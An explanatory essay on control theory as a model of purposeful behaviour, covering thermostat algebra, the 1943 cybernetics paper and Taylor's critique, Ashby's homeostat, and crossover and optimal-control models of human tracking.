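# Control theory as a model of human behaviour, Newell's objections, and whether agents can set their own goals

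## What is a control system, and in what sense does it have a goal?

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that deals with bringing a changing system to a desired condition or keeping it there. A thermostat, for example, holds a room at a steady temperature, and a cruise control holds a car at a steady speed. In the 1920s the physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word homeostasis for an organism's similar ability to keep its internal conditions steady while its surroundings change. *Historical Introduction*, the opening chapter of a control theory textbook for physicists, lists core temperature, glucose and sodium among the things the body regulates. From the 1940s a number of engineers, mathematicians and psychologists proposed that purposeful human action, such as reaching for a cup or steering a bicycle, also consists in acting to keep some quantity near a target.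 The field that grew up around this idea became known as cybernetics.

Allen Newell (1927–1992), an American computer scientist and psychologist, spent his career on a single question, the nature of the mind (Laird and Rosenbloom, *In Pursuit of Mind*, 1992). He met the social scientist Herbert Simon in 1952, and with the programmer Cliff Shaw they wrote some of the first artificial intelligence programs, as Simon described in his memoir of Newell, *Allen Newell* (1997). Newell's view of control theory matters because he accepted its central claim but looked for the workings of intelligence in programs that manipulate symbols. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), he held that cybernetics, and a 1943 paper on feedback in particular, had settled whether a machine can have a purpose.

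Both approaches use the word "goal" and leave open where goals come from. The question is easiest to see in a system simple enough to analyse completely.

### A heated room

In a heated room, a thermometer measures the temperature, p. The occupant has set a dial to the temperature she wants, r, which engineers call the reference value or set point. A controller subtracts p from r to get the error, r − p, which drives a heater. The heater warms the room and so changes the thermometer's reading, which completes a loop of causes called a control loop. Anything else that changes the temperature, such as wind, an open door or a party of guests, is a disturbance, d.

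An ordinary household thermostat only switches a furnace on and off. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a chapter from an engineering textbook, describes one on a winter morning. With the dial at 65 °F, the furnace runs until the room is slightly warmer than that, then stays off until the room is slightly cooler, so the temperature cycles around the setting. The algebra is simpler for a heater whose output is proportional to the error, which is the difference between the setting and the room temperature. The gain, G, is how strongly the loop responds to each degree of error.

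Let d stand for the temperature at which the room would settle with the heater off, and measure the heater's output by the number of degrees it adds. An error of one degree then adds G degrees of warmth, and the room settles at

p = G(r − p) + d

The temperature p appears on both sides because it depends on the heat and the heat depends on it. Multiplying out the bracket and collecting the terms in p gives

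p + Gp = Gr + d

p = (Gr + d)/(1 + G)

Suppose the dial is set to 20 °C and the unheated room would be at 10 °C. With a gain of 9, the room settles at (180 + 10)/10 = 19.0 °C. With a gain of 99, it settles at (1980 + 10)/100 = 19.9 °C. As the gain grows, Gr becomes much larger than d, and the temperature approaches whatever value the dial is set to.

The loop's advantage over a heater without a thermometer appears when the weather changes. If a cold front takes the unheated temperature from 10 down to 5, a heater that always adds ten degrees lets the room fall from 20 to 15. The loop with a gain of 9 lets it fall from 19.0 to 18.5, and the loop with a gain of 99 from 19.9 to 19.85. The loop divides every disturbance by 1 + G, and it needs no information about the cold front to do this because it measures only the room's temperature.

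The textbook chapter applies the same algebra to a cruise control with a reference speed of 65 miles per hour. If the controller holds the throttle at the position that suits a level road, a hill with a 1% grade slows the car by 5 miles per hour. If the controller uses the speedometer, and the combined gain of controller and engine is 100, the same hill slows the car by only 5/101, or about 0.05, miles per hour. However, the car now runs slightly below the reference speed on a level road, at 64.4 miles per hour.

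That shortfall in the car corresponds to the room's missing degree. If the room ever reached exactly 20, the error would be zero, the heater would give no heat, and the room would cool. A purely proportional loop therefore needs some remaining error to keep heating. The occupant can compensate by turning the dial up to about 21.1, which with a gain of 9 brings the room to 20, but only while the unheated temperature stays at 10. A more robust remedy is integral action, in which the controller adds up the error over time and keeps increasing the heat while any error remains. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion page to another control textbook, says more generally that the proportional term pushes the system back towards its target without forcing the error to zero, while the integral term removes the steady error.

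### Negative feedback, delay and oscillation

The feedback in these examples is negative, meaning that the loop counteracts the error. If the thermostat were wired backwards, so that a cold room shut the heater off and a warm room turned it up, the feedback would be positive, and each departure from the target would lead to a larger one. Positive feedback also occurs in nature. Melting ice exposes darker ground or water, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice.

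Even a correctly wired loop can swing above and below its target if its corrections arrive late. Suppose a room is heated by a heavy radiator that takes twenty minutes to warm up or cool down. When the room is cold, the controller turns the heat fully on. It cuts the heat when the thermometer reaches 20 degrees, but the radiator is still hot and warms the room to 22. The heat then stays off until the room drops below 20, and the room keeps cooling while the radiator warms up. Each correction takes effect after the error has changed. The swings die away if the gain is low, but at high gain they can grow because a late correction can exceed the error that prompted it.

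This problem became famous through steam engines. In the late 1780s James Watt and Matthew Boulton fitted their engines with a governor, a pair of heavy balls that swung outwards as the engine sped up and closed the steam valve. Governors tended to make an engine "hunt", speeding up and slowing down around the desired rate, and in 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell published the first theoretical analysis of when such a system settles. A public-address system that squeals when its microphone picks up its own loudspeakers is another example of a loop with too much gain. Raising the gain brings the heated room from 19.0 to 19.9 but risks instability, so designers set the gain as high as they can for accuracy while keeping the system stable.

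A loop of this kind also cannot look ahead. The textbook chapter compares simple feedback to driving in thick fog, when the driver can see only the road immediately in front of the car. On a clear day, the driver sees a bend coming and prepares for it. Engineers call the use of such advance information feedforward, and they combine it with feedback where they can. For example, a power station can raise steam before the evening demand arrives because its operators know the daily pattern.

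### Where the reference value comes from

There is some reason to say that the thermostat's goal is a room at 20 °C. The heater works harder when a window is open and less when the sun warms the room, so the temperature stays nearly the same. Varying the means to keep the same result is much of what people mean when they call an action purposeful. The loop also has a standard of failure, which is the temperature set on the dial. If the room is stuck at 14 °C because the heater is too small, the system has failed by that standard, whereas a stone at 14 °C has not failed at anything.

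The goal is a thin one, though. It concerns the measured quantity, and the measured quantity may come apart from what anyone cares about. If the thermostat hangs in a living room near a roaring fire, the study can stay uncomfortably cold with the loop in perfect order. A story in *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* has a person in the role of controller. A new employee at a nitroglycerin factory has instructions to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. The supervisor comes by on a routine tour, realises that the batch is dangerously hot, and finds the man holding the thermometer under a cold tap. He had reduced the error, as instructed. (They got out just before the explosion.)

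The other limitation is that the two equations above determine p from a given r but contain no rule for choosing r. The formula works equally well for 12 °C, 20 °C or 30 °C, and increasing the gain doesn't make any of these settings more correct than the others. Someone or something outside the loop has to supply r. *Basic Control Concepts*, a training text on process control, describes a person running an industrial process by hand, watching a gauge and adjusting a valve, and locates the set point "in the operator's mind". Automating the loop removes the need to watch and adjust by hand, but the operator still has to choose the set point.

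Some thermostats now adjust r, the desired temperature, themselves. They use a motion detector to learn when people are likely to be at home and change r accordingly. But the rule for changing r serves a further standard, roughly that the house should be warm when people are in it and cheap to run when they are not. The designers supplied this standard rather than leaving the device to learn it. If they added another mechanism to adjust the standard, we could ask where that mechanism's own standard came from.

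### Optimal control: a cost in place of a target

From the middle of the twentieth century, control theorists developed a more general way to specify what a system should do. In optimal control, the designer starts with a cost rather than a reference value. The cost is a formula that scores each possible course of events, and a mathematical procedure finds the actions over time that minimize the total. Richard Bellman and Rudolph Kalman in the United States and Lev Pontryagin in the Soviet Union did much of the founding work, and the Apollo moon landings were among the early successes. Scoring formulas of this type are called objectives, a term that also covers rewards and utilities, which are maximized rather than minimized.

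The heated room gives a small example, with time left out. Call the warming from the heater u, so that p = u + d, and let the cost be

(r − p)² + λu²

The first term penalises discomfort and the second penalises fuel. The number λ (lambda) sets the price of fuel relative to discomfort. A little calculus shows that the cheapest choice is u = (r − d)/(1 + λ). With r = 20, d = 10 and λ = 1/9, the heater should add 9 degrees, which puts the room at 19.0 °C. With λ = 1/99 the answer is 19.9 °C. These are the temperatures that the feedback loop reached with gains of 9 and 99, and the agreement is exact: in this simple case a proportional loop with gain G settles just where a cost-minimiser would if fuel had the price 1/G. An observer with only the room temperature to go on could not say which of the two was at work. (Whether one can reason backwards from behaviour to a cost is the problem of inverse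 optimal control.)

Computing u from the formula requires knowing the unheated temperature and the effect of the heater, while the feedback loop needs only its thermometer. This difference mattered in practice. According to *Historical Introduction*, optimal methods did well in aerospace, where engineers could model the system accurately, and poorly in paper mills and chemical plants, where they could not. Many practical engineers went back to proportional, integral and derivative control, an older method that responds to the error, its running total and its rate of change.

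Optimal control does more than restate the thermostat, because minimising a cost can generate reference values. If electricity is cheap before dawn, a controller that minimises the day's cost may heat the house to 22 °C at five in the morning and then let it coast. The controller calculated the 22 °C target without anybody entering it, and in that sense it sets some of its own targets. But the minimisation takes the cost formula as given, including the preferred temperature, the price of fuel and the decision to square the error, much as the loop takes r as given. According to the same chapter, control theorists try to make a system's behaviour better, which implies somebody for whom it is better, and engineers build machines to accomplish tasks set in advance.

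### Four things that "setting a goal" can mean

The examples so far have used the phrase "setting a goal" loosely, which matters once the subject is people. The phrase can refer to at least four different events.

A woman turns the thermostat down from 20 to 17 before going to bed. This changes the reference value, but not the control loop or the quantity it controls.

A man who wants to visit his sister finds his car is out of fuel, so he looks for a petrol station. He has derived a subgoal, a goal he adopts because reaching it helps him reach another. If his sister rings to say she is away, he no longer has a reason to look for the petrol station.

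A student comes home hungry, with an essay due in the morning, and decides to eat first. She already had both goals and only chose which to pursue now.

A boy takes up the piano because his parents promise him a bicycle. Years later he plays every evening with no audience, and would keep playing even if it never brought him any reward. Playing has become a new final end for him, something he pursues for its own sake.

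The answer to whether agents can set their own goals may differ in each case. A timer that lowers the dial at eleven every night changes a reference value, but hardly anyone would say it has a will of its own. The optimal controller that heats the house before dawn has derived something close to a subgoal. Neither example helps much with the pianist, and anyone who argues from the timer to the pianist without comment has switched to a different question. The pianist acquired a new final end, but it would be odd to say that he set it, since he may never have decided to love playing.

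## What did the first cyberneticians claim about human purpose?

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, extended the idea of feedback from machines to animals and people. "Teleology" means explaining things by the ends they serve. Scientists distrusted it because it seemed to let a future event, the end, cause a present one. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow thought feedback could make it respectable again, and Newell credited their paper with settling whether a machine can have a purpose.

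### The aircraft predictor

The paper grew out of a wartime problem. Early in the Second World War, anti-aircraft guns could hit slow bombers but did badly against fighters. As Malapi-Nelson recounts in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (2015), a shell could take twenty seconds to reach the right height, and by then the target might be two miles further on. The gunner had to aim at where the plane would be, while the pilot tried to make that hard to predict.

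Wiener, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had studied the mathematics of irregular motion, such as the jitter of dust particles. He proposed a machine that would forecast an aircraft's position from its recent path. In January 1941 he hired Bigelow, an active pilot, who pointed out that a pilot under fire can make only certain moves, because too sharp a turn can break the aircraft. This made the task a statistical one of estimating where the plane was most likely to be next, given its last several seconds of flight.

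To get data, Bigelow built a simulator in which a white spot of light travelled around the walls of a room, jumping whenever it crossed a corner. A volunteer tried to cover it with a red spot, using a joystick that responded late. Malapi-Nelson takes the volunteer to stand for the gunner, but the historian Peter Galison thinks he stood for the pilot. The volunteers behaved so consistently that the predictor could pick up an individual's habits. One visiting supervisor called its forecasts one second ahead "positively uncanny", and another threatened to saw through the table legs to look for hidden wires.

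The army needed something sooner and used a simpler predictor from Bell Laboratories instead. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering writes that Wiener's project did not succeed, but that it started him thinking of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the present state and an intended one. Later experimenters measured people's performance on such tracking tasks much more carefully.

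The work also suggested a link with medicine. Wiener and Bigelow knew that a loop with late or excessive corrections can overshoot its target by more each time, like the room with the slow radiator. Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any illness made a patient do the same when reaching for a pencil. Wiener recalled, in a passage Nahas quotes in *Organisms as Agents* (2025), that Rosenblueth answered at once that one did. Doctors called it purpose tremor and often saw it after injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The patient looks normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. The 1943 paper therefore proposed that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The resemblance between a patient and a faulty machine doesn't prove this, but it gave physiologists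 a definite hypothesis to test.

### Four divisions of behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues chose to record only how an object and its surroundings affect each other. They contrasted this method with functional study, which examines the object's internal organisation. They defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, then divided behaviour four times, each time keeping the part that interested them.

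The first cyberneticians began by separating active from passive behaviour according to the source of the energy. A thrown stone is passive because the thrower supplies the energy. A soaring bird is also passive because, although it steers, the wind supplies the energy.

They then divided active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. The behaviour of a torpedo that steers itself towards a ship is purposeful by this definition. A clock's behaviour is not, even though a clockmaker designed it for a purpose, because its hands go round without approaching any final condition. An ordinary gun's behaviour is also purposeless, since the gun works the same way whether the owner aims it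 or fires at random.

The first cyberneticians held that purposeful behaviour may or may not use feedback. By feedback they meant negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that uses it. A snake striking at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because the strike is over before any signal could travel from the snake's eye to its brain and on to the muscles.

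The last division concerned prediction. An amoeba simply follows whatever attracts it. A cat runs towards where the mouse will be, which the authors called first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. Shooting with a bow takes a still higher order. In their view, a bloodhound on a trail predicts nothing, because it can smell only how near the source is. They suggested that people may differ from other mammals partly in the order of prediction they can manage.

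The scheme applies equally to machines and organisms, and this was its main attraction for the authors. They claimed that the same broad kinds of behaviour occur in both, but they also listed several internal differences, for example that organisms consist largely of proteins and machines largely of metal.

### Does purpose need feedback?

The paper's boldest claim is that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back". This seems to conflict with its example of the snake's strike, which it classes as purposeful but without feedback. Nahas suggests that the two are consistent if every purposeful act needs some signal from the goal to start it, but only teleological acts need signals throughout. The snake, for example, has to see the frog before it strikes.

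This removes most of the contradiction but also most of the claim. A single glimpse before the strike does not correct an error, so it isn't negative feedback in the paper's sense. The paper also mentions a machine set to run into a lamp although it cannot detect light, and this machine never receives a signal from its goal. The statistician Cosma Shalizi remarks in his notebook *Cybernetics* (1996) that animals have control without feedback. The narrower claim that survives is that feedback keeps an action on target when the target moves or something pushes the action off course.

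The definition of purpose has a similar problem. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" admits that the phrase "may be interpreted" is vague, and defends it by appealing to voluntary action. A person who decides to drink selects that purpose, and the movements follow without his ordering particular muscles to contract in a particular sequence. An experimenter who stimulates the motor area of the brain gets a movement but no purpose, and the paper offers this as the reason physiologists had made so little progress with voluntary action. The observation is good, and control theory fits it well, because a loop given a target works out the movements as it goes. But a person knows from the inside which purpose he has selected, and the paper had set out to study objects only from the outside.

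The cyberneticians had a stronger answer to the old worry about future causes. The sound reaching the torpedo turns its rudder immediately, and the turn changes the sound that reaches it a moment later. As Gary Cziko explains in *The Engineering of Purpose*, present causes have present effects, but they run in a circle. The paper itself is less clear, since it calls purpose "quite independent of causality". Nahas prefers to read this as meaning that causes belong to the study of an object's insides, and purposes to the study of its behaviour.

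### Taylor's objections

By 1950 Wiener's book *Cybernetics* had made these ideas famous. That year the philosopher Richard Taylor criticized the earlier paper in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, complaining that he objected to almost everything in the original paper. Taylor then answered their reply, and the journal Philosophy of Science published the whole exchange in a single issue.

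Some of Taylor's objections were to definitions. If behaviour is any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, then a rock that lies still while animals walk past it is behaving. This objection is correct but matters little, because the paper's later divisions exclude the rock. His objection to the word "correlation" is more serious. The paper does not define it, and Taylor took it in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. But everything ends up in some relation to something. Suppose a wall clock stops at eleven. Its hands have reached a definite position at a definite time, and the definition alone does not explain why stopping at eleven was not the clock's goal. Rózsahegyi (1969), in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a Hungarian article on the cybernetic idea of an inner goal, uses this example and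 gives the natural answer that nothing in the clock's mechanism refers to eleven o'clock, whereas the torpedo's mechanism continually responds to the ship.

Taylor also imagined a ship pulling a torpedo towards itself by a rope tied to the torpedo's nose. The torpedo will hit the ship, and the rope will pull it back if a wave knocks it sideways. Malapi-Nelson reports that Taylor took this to show how little the cyberneticians' "teleological machine" had to do with purpose. The example fails under the 1943 wording, because the ship supplies the energy, which makes the torpedo's behaviour passive. But in their reply Rosenblueth and Wiener revised the scheme so that passive behaviour, such as a compass needle's, could be purposeful. That left them much less reason to exclude the towed torpedo. They would have done better to keep the original restriction, because a self-steering torpedo, unlike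 a towed one, detects its error and uses its own fuel to reduce it.

A more serious objection was that nobody can identify a machine's goal without assuming some person's purposes. Rosenblueth and Wiener denied this. According to Rózsahegyi, they said that the designer's aims were irrelevant, and that the goal is the source of the sound for an acoustic torpedo, the light for a light-seeking machine, and the rabbit for a mechanical dog chasing a rabbit. They also described a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. Cziko quotes them as asking "What important difference will there be in our analysis" if machinery drives the car rather than a person.

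There may be no important difference in how the two cars steer, since both turn left when the man dodges left. But suppose the driver hears on the radio that she is chasing the wrong man. She brakes because she no longer has a reason to chase him. The automatic car drives on unless its builder foresaw such a message and gave it some way to respond. Even an observer who looks only at behaviour has to account for this difference.

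Taylor's second paper took a similar direction. He granted that his opponents had clarified their position and had rightly complained that he offered no account of his own, so he now explained purposeful behaviour by what an agent wants and believes. The beliefs need not be conscious. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor also observed that people do not have to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do. He noted that the cybernetic thesis was not new, since the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had discussed almost the same one in 1917, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. Nahas adds that Wiener had known Perry at Harvard, where several philosophers and psychologists already treated purpose as a pattern in behaviour.

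An account in terms of wants and beliefs has an advantage when a person seeks something that does not exist. An explorer who spends years looking for the fountain of youth behaves as purposefully as anyone, but there is no fountain to send him signals or for him to reach a "correlation" with. The philosopher Israel Scheffler, as Rózsahegyi reports, raised a related difficulty. If the goal is a final condition, it lies in the future and cannot guide the torpedo now. If the goal is whatever sends the signals, it must already exist, so it is an object such as a ship and not a final condition.

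The heated room suggests a partial answer. A thermostat with too small a heater still has a target, although the room never reaches it, because the target is a setting in the controller and the signals come from the room as it is. So feedback can handle a goal that never comes about, and the mistake of 1943 was to say that the signals come from the goal. But a number isn't enough for the explorer, who needs some description of the fountain and a way of telling that the pool in front of him isn't it. This answer also requires looking inside the object to see what it compares its measurements with, which "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" was meant to avoid.

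Rózsahegyi thinks each side is partly right about where a machine's goal comes from. Human aims alone cannot explain what is special about the torpedo, because a hunting rifle carries out human aims too. The difference is that the target affects how the torpedo works but not how the rifle works. But an engineer could also build a device that receives the same signals and steers away from their source. Whether a device approaches or flees depends on how it was built, and to explain that we have to mention the people who built it. This seems right. Rosenblueth and Wiener could describe what the torpedo was doing without mentioning its designer, but they could not explain why it sought ships.

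### Ashby's homeostat

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby went further and built a machine that reorganised its own feedback. He called it the homeostat, after Walter Cannon's term "homeostasis". He finished it in 1948 and described it at length in *Design for a Brain* (1952).

Its principle is easiest to see in a modified thermostat. Suppose the dial is set to 20 °C, the unheated room would be at 10, and the occupants can tolerate anything from 16 to 24. Temperature here stands for what Ashby called an essential variable, a quantity that must stay within limits for an organism to survive. The controller has 25 possible gains, the whole numbers from −12 to 12, where a negative gain means the heater is wired backwards. A second mechanism monitors the temperature and does nothing while it stays within the tolerable range. If the temperature leaves that range, the mechanism picks one of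 the 25 gains at random, waits, and picks again if the room has not recovered.

With the formula for the heated room, p = (Gr + d)/(1 + G), a gain of 1 gives 15 °C, which is too cold, and a gain of 2 gives 16.7 °C, which is acceptable. Of the 25 settings, only the eleven from 2 to 12 work, so the mechanism will need a little over two tries on average. It can repair a thermostat that someone has wired backwards, although it has no information about wiring. If the unheated temperature then falls to 0 °C, a gain of 2 gives only 13.3 °C, which is too cold, and the search starts again.

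The real homeostat had four linked units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The magnet's position controlled an electric current that fed into all four units, so moving one magnet disturbed the rest. The essential variables were the positions of the magnets, which had to stay near the centre. When a magnet swung too far, a stepping switch in its unit moved to the next of 25 positions, changing the strength and direction of a connection. Ashby had taken the values from a table of random numbers. The four switches allowed 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. When Ashby reversed a connection by hand, the magnets could swing to their limits while the switches kept stepping, until the machine reached a combination that brought all four magnets back to the centre. He called this ability ultrastability. It requires two feedback loops, a fast one that corrects ordinary disturbances and a slow one that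 changes the fast one when it fails.

Random search of this sort is very slow. If twenty settings each have an even chance of being right, and the machine can detect only when all twenty are right, it will need about a million tries on average. Ashby argued that large systems can adapt in a reasonable time only if they can get some parts right and keep them while they work on the others. William Powers later made a similar search, which he called reorganisation, central to his theory of human behaviour.

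The homeostat could change a good deal about itself, including which way its parts pushed each other and how hard. The modified thermostat could also draw its dial setting at random, as well as its gain. It would then change its own reference value, which is the first of the four things that "setting a goal" can mean. But it would keep or reject each new value according to whether the room stayed between 16 and 24 °C. The designer chose those limits, decided that temperature was the quantity that mattered, supplied the list of settings, and wrote the rule that the search begins when the limits are crossed. Random change does not alter any of these. The machine also does not look for the best setting. It may stop at a gain of 2, which leaves the room at 16.7 °C, when a gain of 12 would have given 19.2 °C.

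Ashby meant the homeostat as a model of a living thing. At a conference in 1952 he said he would treat an organism as a mechanism whose fundamental task is "keeping itself alive", and he compared its essential variables to a ship's dials, whose readings must stay within a certain range. Nahas objects that the readings on the dials have nothing to do with the ship's continued existence. That depends on the dial, but the objection certainly applies to the homeostat, since a magnet at the end of its travel does the machine no harm. An animal that overheats dies, so its limits have a basis that the homeostat's lack. Nobody had to choose the animal's limits, and the animal did not choose them itself.

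Physiologists already knew that the body's targets can change. In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch credits Cannon with pointing out that demands on the body may alter the value it seeks. A blood pressure that suits a sleeper would not suit a runner. But the change serves a further requirement, that the muscles get enough oxygen, and the body does not adopt that requirement during the run. Gordon Pask, a later cybernetician, tried to widen the notion of a goal beyond such fixed requirements.

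The early cyberneticians could explain how a hand reaches a glass without anyone planning each muscle's contraction, why the hand shakes when the corrections go wrong, and how a system might become stable again after someone scrambles its connections. They did not explain why the person wanted the glass. In the words of the 1943 paper, "we merely trip the purpose and the reaction follows automatically", and the theory is about the reaction. The patient with the tremor may have reached for the glass because he was thirsty or because his doctor asked him to, and the same loop would guide his hand either way.

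## How well do control models predict what people do?

The cyberneticians of 1943 wrote about people reaching and aiming but published no measurements of them. During the Second World War, engineers and psychologists in Britain were measuring gunners, because they were building guns that a soldier aimed by controlling a motor and needed to know how he would behave as part of the machine.

Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer, had men track targets with a simulated tank turret. The gunner moved a spring-loaded grip to keep his sights on the target, and Tustin compared the grip's movements with the aiming error. McRuer and Krendel (1974) recount in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* that he hoped to find a roughly linear relationship, in which twice the error brings twice the response. The mathematics of servomechanisms, motors that follow a command by feedback, would then describe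 the gunner as well as the gun. The men were not quite that regular, so Tustin divided a gunner's output into the part that the best linear law accounts for and a remainder, which engineers later called the remnant.

The Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik, whose work on the subject came out after his death in 1945, also treated the operator as an element in a control loop, but he described tracking as "intermittent corrections" made up of "ballistic movements", which run their course once launched (quoted in Gaines, 1969, *Linear and Nonlinear Models of the Human Controller*). A recording that Gaines prints suggests how both men could be right. An operator follows a target that swings back and forth every ten seconds, using a machine with an adjustable lag. At a lag of about a quarter of a second, his small separate movements together form a smooth swing, slightly late. At 0.7 seconds,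 the separate movements are large enough to swamp the swing. A linear law describes the first stretch well and the second badly, though they are only a few seconds apart.

### The crossover model

Before the war, two British aeronautical researchers wrote that a mathematical theory of piloted flight was almost impossible because pilots change their methods to suit each machine. Pilots do adapt in this way, but the combined behaviour of pilot and machine is regular, and the most successful model of human control describes that combined behaviour.

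In the standard experiment, a random signal moves a target, and a screen shows the operator only the error, which is the gap between the target and the machine's output. The operator tries to keep the error at zero by moving a stick. The experimenters then change what the stick controls. It may set the output's position, its speed (roughly as a steering wheel sets how fast a car's heading changes), or its acceleration (as in a spacecraft with no damping, which keeps turning after the pilot lets go). McRuer and Krendel compared recordings of the error and the stick's movements and found a different relationship between them in each case.

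| What the stick sets | What the operator's output follows | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The running total of the error | 0.18 s |
| Speed | The error itself | 0.14 s |
| Acceleration | The rate of change of the error | 0.43 s |

(A professional instructor pilot produced the second and third recordings, and a fairly untrained non-pilot the first.)

The pattern appears when the operator and the machine are put in series. A stick that sets speed already adds up the operator's commands over time, so he can simply respond in proportion to the error. A stick that sets position adds nothing up, and he does the adding. A stick that sets acceleration adds up twice, and he undoes one of the two by responding to how fast the error is changing. The combination always comes to the same thing, a single running total with a delay:

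speed of the output at time t = ω_c × (error at time t − τ)

Here τ is the delay and ω_c measures how strongly the operator responds to an error. If ω_c is 4 per second and τ is 0.2 seconds, an error of one centimetre makes the output move at four centimetres per second, 0.2 seconds later. *Human Pilot Dynamics in Compensatory Systems* (McRuer, Graham and colleagues, 1965), a report for the US Air Force, sets out the theory and describes experiments that varied both the machine and the motion of the target.

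ω_c is also the frequency at which the response crosses over from being larger than the error to being smaller, which gives the "crossover model" its name. Suppose the error swings back and forth at a frequency of ω radians per second (a full cycle is about 6.28 radians). The more slowly it swings, the more its running total builds up before the swing reverses, so the response is ω_c/ω times as large as the error. The loop therefore corrects well at frequencies below ω_c and has little effect at frequencies above it. The model is most accurate near ω_c.

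The same two numbers show how close the operator is to losing control. A running total lags a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, behind the swing it adds up. The delay adds a further ω_c × τ. With a crossover frequency of 4 radians per second and a delay of 0.2 seconds, this is 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees. If the total lag at crossover reached 180 degrees, each correction would arrive half a cycle late and push in the direction of the next swing, as the hot radiator did in the heated room. The distance from that point is the phase margin:

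180° − 90° − 46° = 44°

With about 0.19 seconds more delay, this operator's swings would stop dying away. The same would happen if he kept his current delay but responded more vigorously, with ω_c at about 7.9. Measured values fall in this region. For a stick that sets speed, McRuer and Krendel give an average ω_c of 4.75 radians per second and an average delay of 0.18 seconds, which leaves a margin of about 40 degrees. For a stick that sets acceleration, the averages are 3.25 radians per second and 0.33 seconds, which leaves less than 30 degrees. This small margin is consistent with the recordings from the acceleration task, where the output shows an almost regular oscillation that was not in the target's motion.

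The model also predicts how accurately a person will track a target. If the target's motion contains frequencies only up to ω_i, well below the crossover frequency ω_c, the mean squared error is about a third of (ω_i/ω_c)² times the mean squared movement of the target. For ω_i = 1 and ω_c = 4, this is 1/48, so a typical error is about 14% of the target's typical movement. Practice raises ω_c until it levels off, and the typical error shrinks in inverse proportion to ω_c. Alcohol has the opposite effect. Gaines reports a 1951 experiment in which an operator who had drunk a good deal responded more weakly and lost much of his ability to use the error's rate of change.

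This requires only two fitted numbers for each combination of machine and target, very few for a description of human behaviour. But the fit is best when the aircraft is easy to fly. Gaines describes a study by Hall, who asked skilled pilots to fly simulated aircraft of varying sluggishness and counted a pilot as linear if the remnant was under 5% of his output. The pilots were linear in aircraft that responded and settled quickly, which were also the ones they liked. In slow aircraft that tended to oscillate, they moved the stick back and forth between its two extremes in what Hall called "rather frantic switching".

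Gaines also argued that the pilot's adaptability could be partly an illusion. If someone with one fixed, jerky strategy moves from an easy machine to a hard one, the linear law that best fits his behaviour changes even though his strategy hasn't. This probably explains some of the variation in the fitted numbers, but it can't easily explain the main result. With a stick that controls speed, an operator responds in proportion to the error. If he did the same with a stick that controls acceleration, the machine would lag 180 degrees behind his movements, his own delay would add to that lag, and his swings would grow however gently he responded. People do control such machines, so they must respond to them differently.

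### People as optimisers with limits

The crossover model describes how a person adjusts but does not derive that adjustment from any underlying assumption. In 1970 David Kleinman, Sheldon Baron and William Levison, at the American firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, published a model that derives it from the assumption that a trained and motivated operator performs as well as his limitations allow.

Baron explains the steps in an overview of this optimal control model. The operator sees the display with random noise and after a delay. From this and an internal model of the machine, he forms the best statistical estimate of what the machine is doing now. He then chooses the action that minimises a quantity, typically the squared error plus a penalty on effort. His hand adds a little more noise and can move only so fast. The investigator specifies the noise levels, the delay, the limit on the hand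 and the quantity to be minimised, then calculates the behaviour from them. When the stick sets acceleration, the operator's response to the rate of change follows from the minimisation, so the model needs no separate rule for it.

Baron compared measured and predicted scores on five tasks, using nearly the same values for the human limitations in each. The scores are the mean squares of the tracking error and of the operator's control movements.

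| Task | Error, measured | Error, predicted | Control, measured | Control, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stick sets position | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Stick sets speed | 0.13 | 0.12 | 4.2 | 3.83 |
| Stick sets acceleration | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1.43 | 1.28 |
| Aircraft pitch | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.0032 | 0.0034 |
| Aircraft roll | 0.03 | 0.026 | 0.080 | 0.086 |

Every prediction is within about 13% of the measurement. In a later study of aircraft landing on short runways, Kleinman and a colleague made their predictions before they saw the test data, and Baron reports that those predictions also agreed very well with the data.

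In one experiment, the model predicted people's total error well but not how they divided their attention. Subjects had to control four independent displays at once, looking straight at one and watching the other three from the corner of the eye. The model predicted a total error score of 4.2, and the subjects scored 4.1. But on the display they were looking at, the model predicted an error of 0.49 and they achieved 0.27, while they did worse on two of the others. Baron's explanation is that shifting attention among the displays made little difference to the total, so subjects had little reason to look for the exact division that minimised it.

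A more general weakness is that, as Baron concedes, there is "no guarantee" that people will optimise the theorist's criterion rather than one of their own. The criterion's penalty on fast stick movements, for example, may represent a physical limit of the muscles or the operator's preference, and the model works the same way in either case. With enough freedom to choose the criterion, a theorist could make almost any behaviour optimal. The model escapes this charge because its constants stayed nearly the same from task to task.

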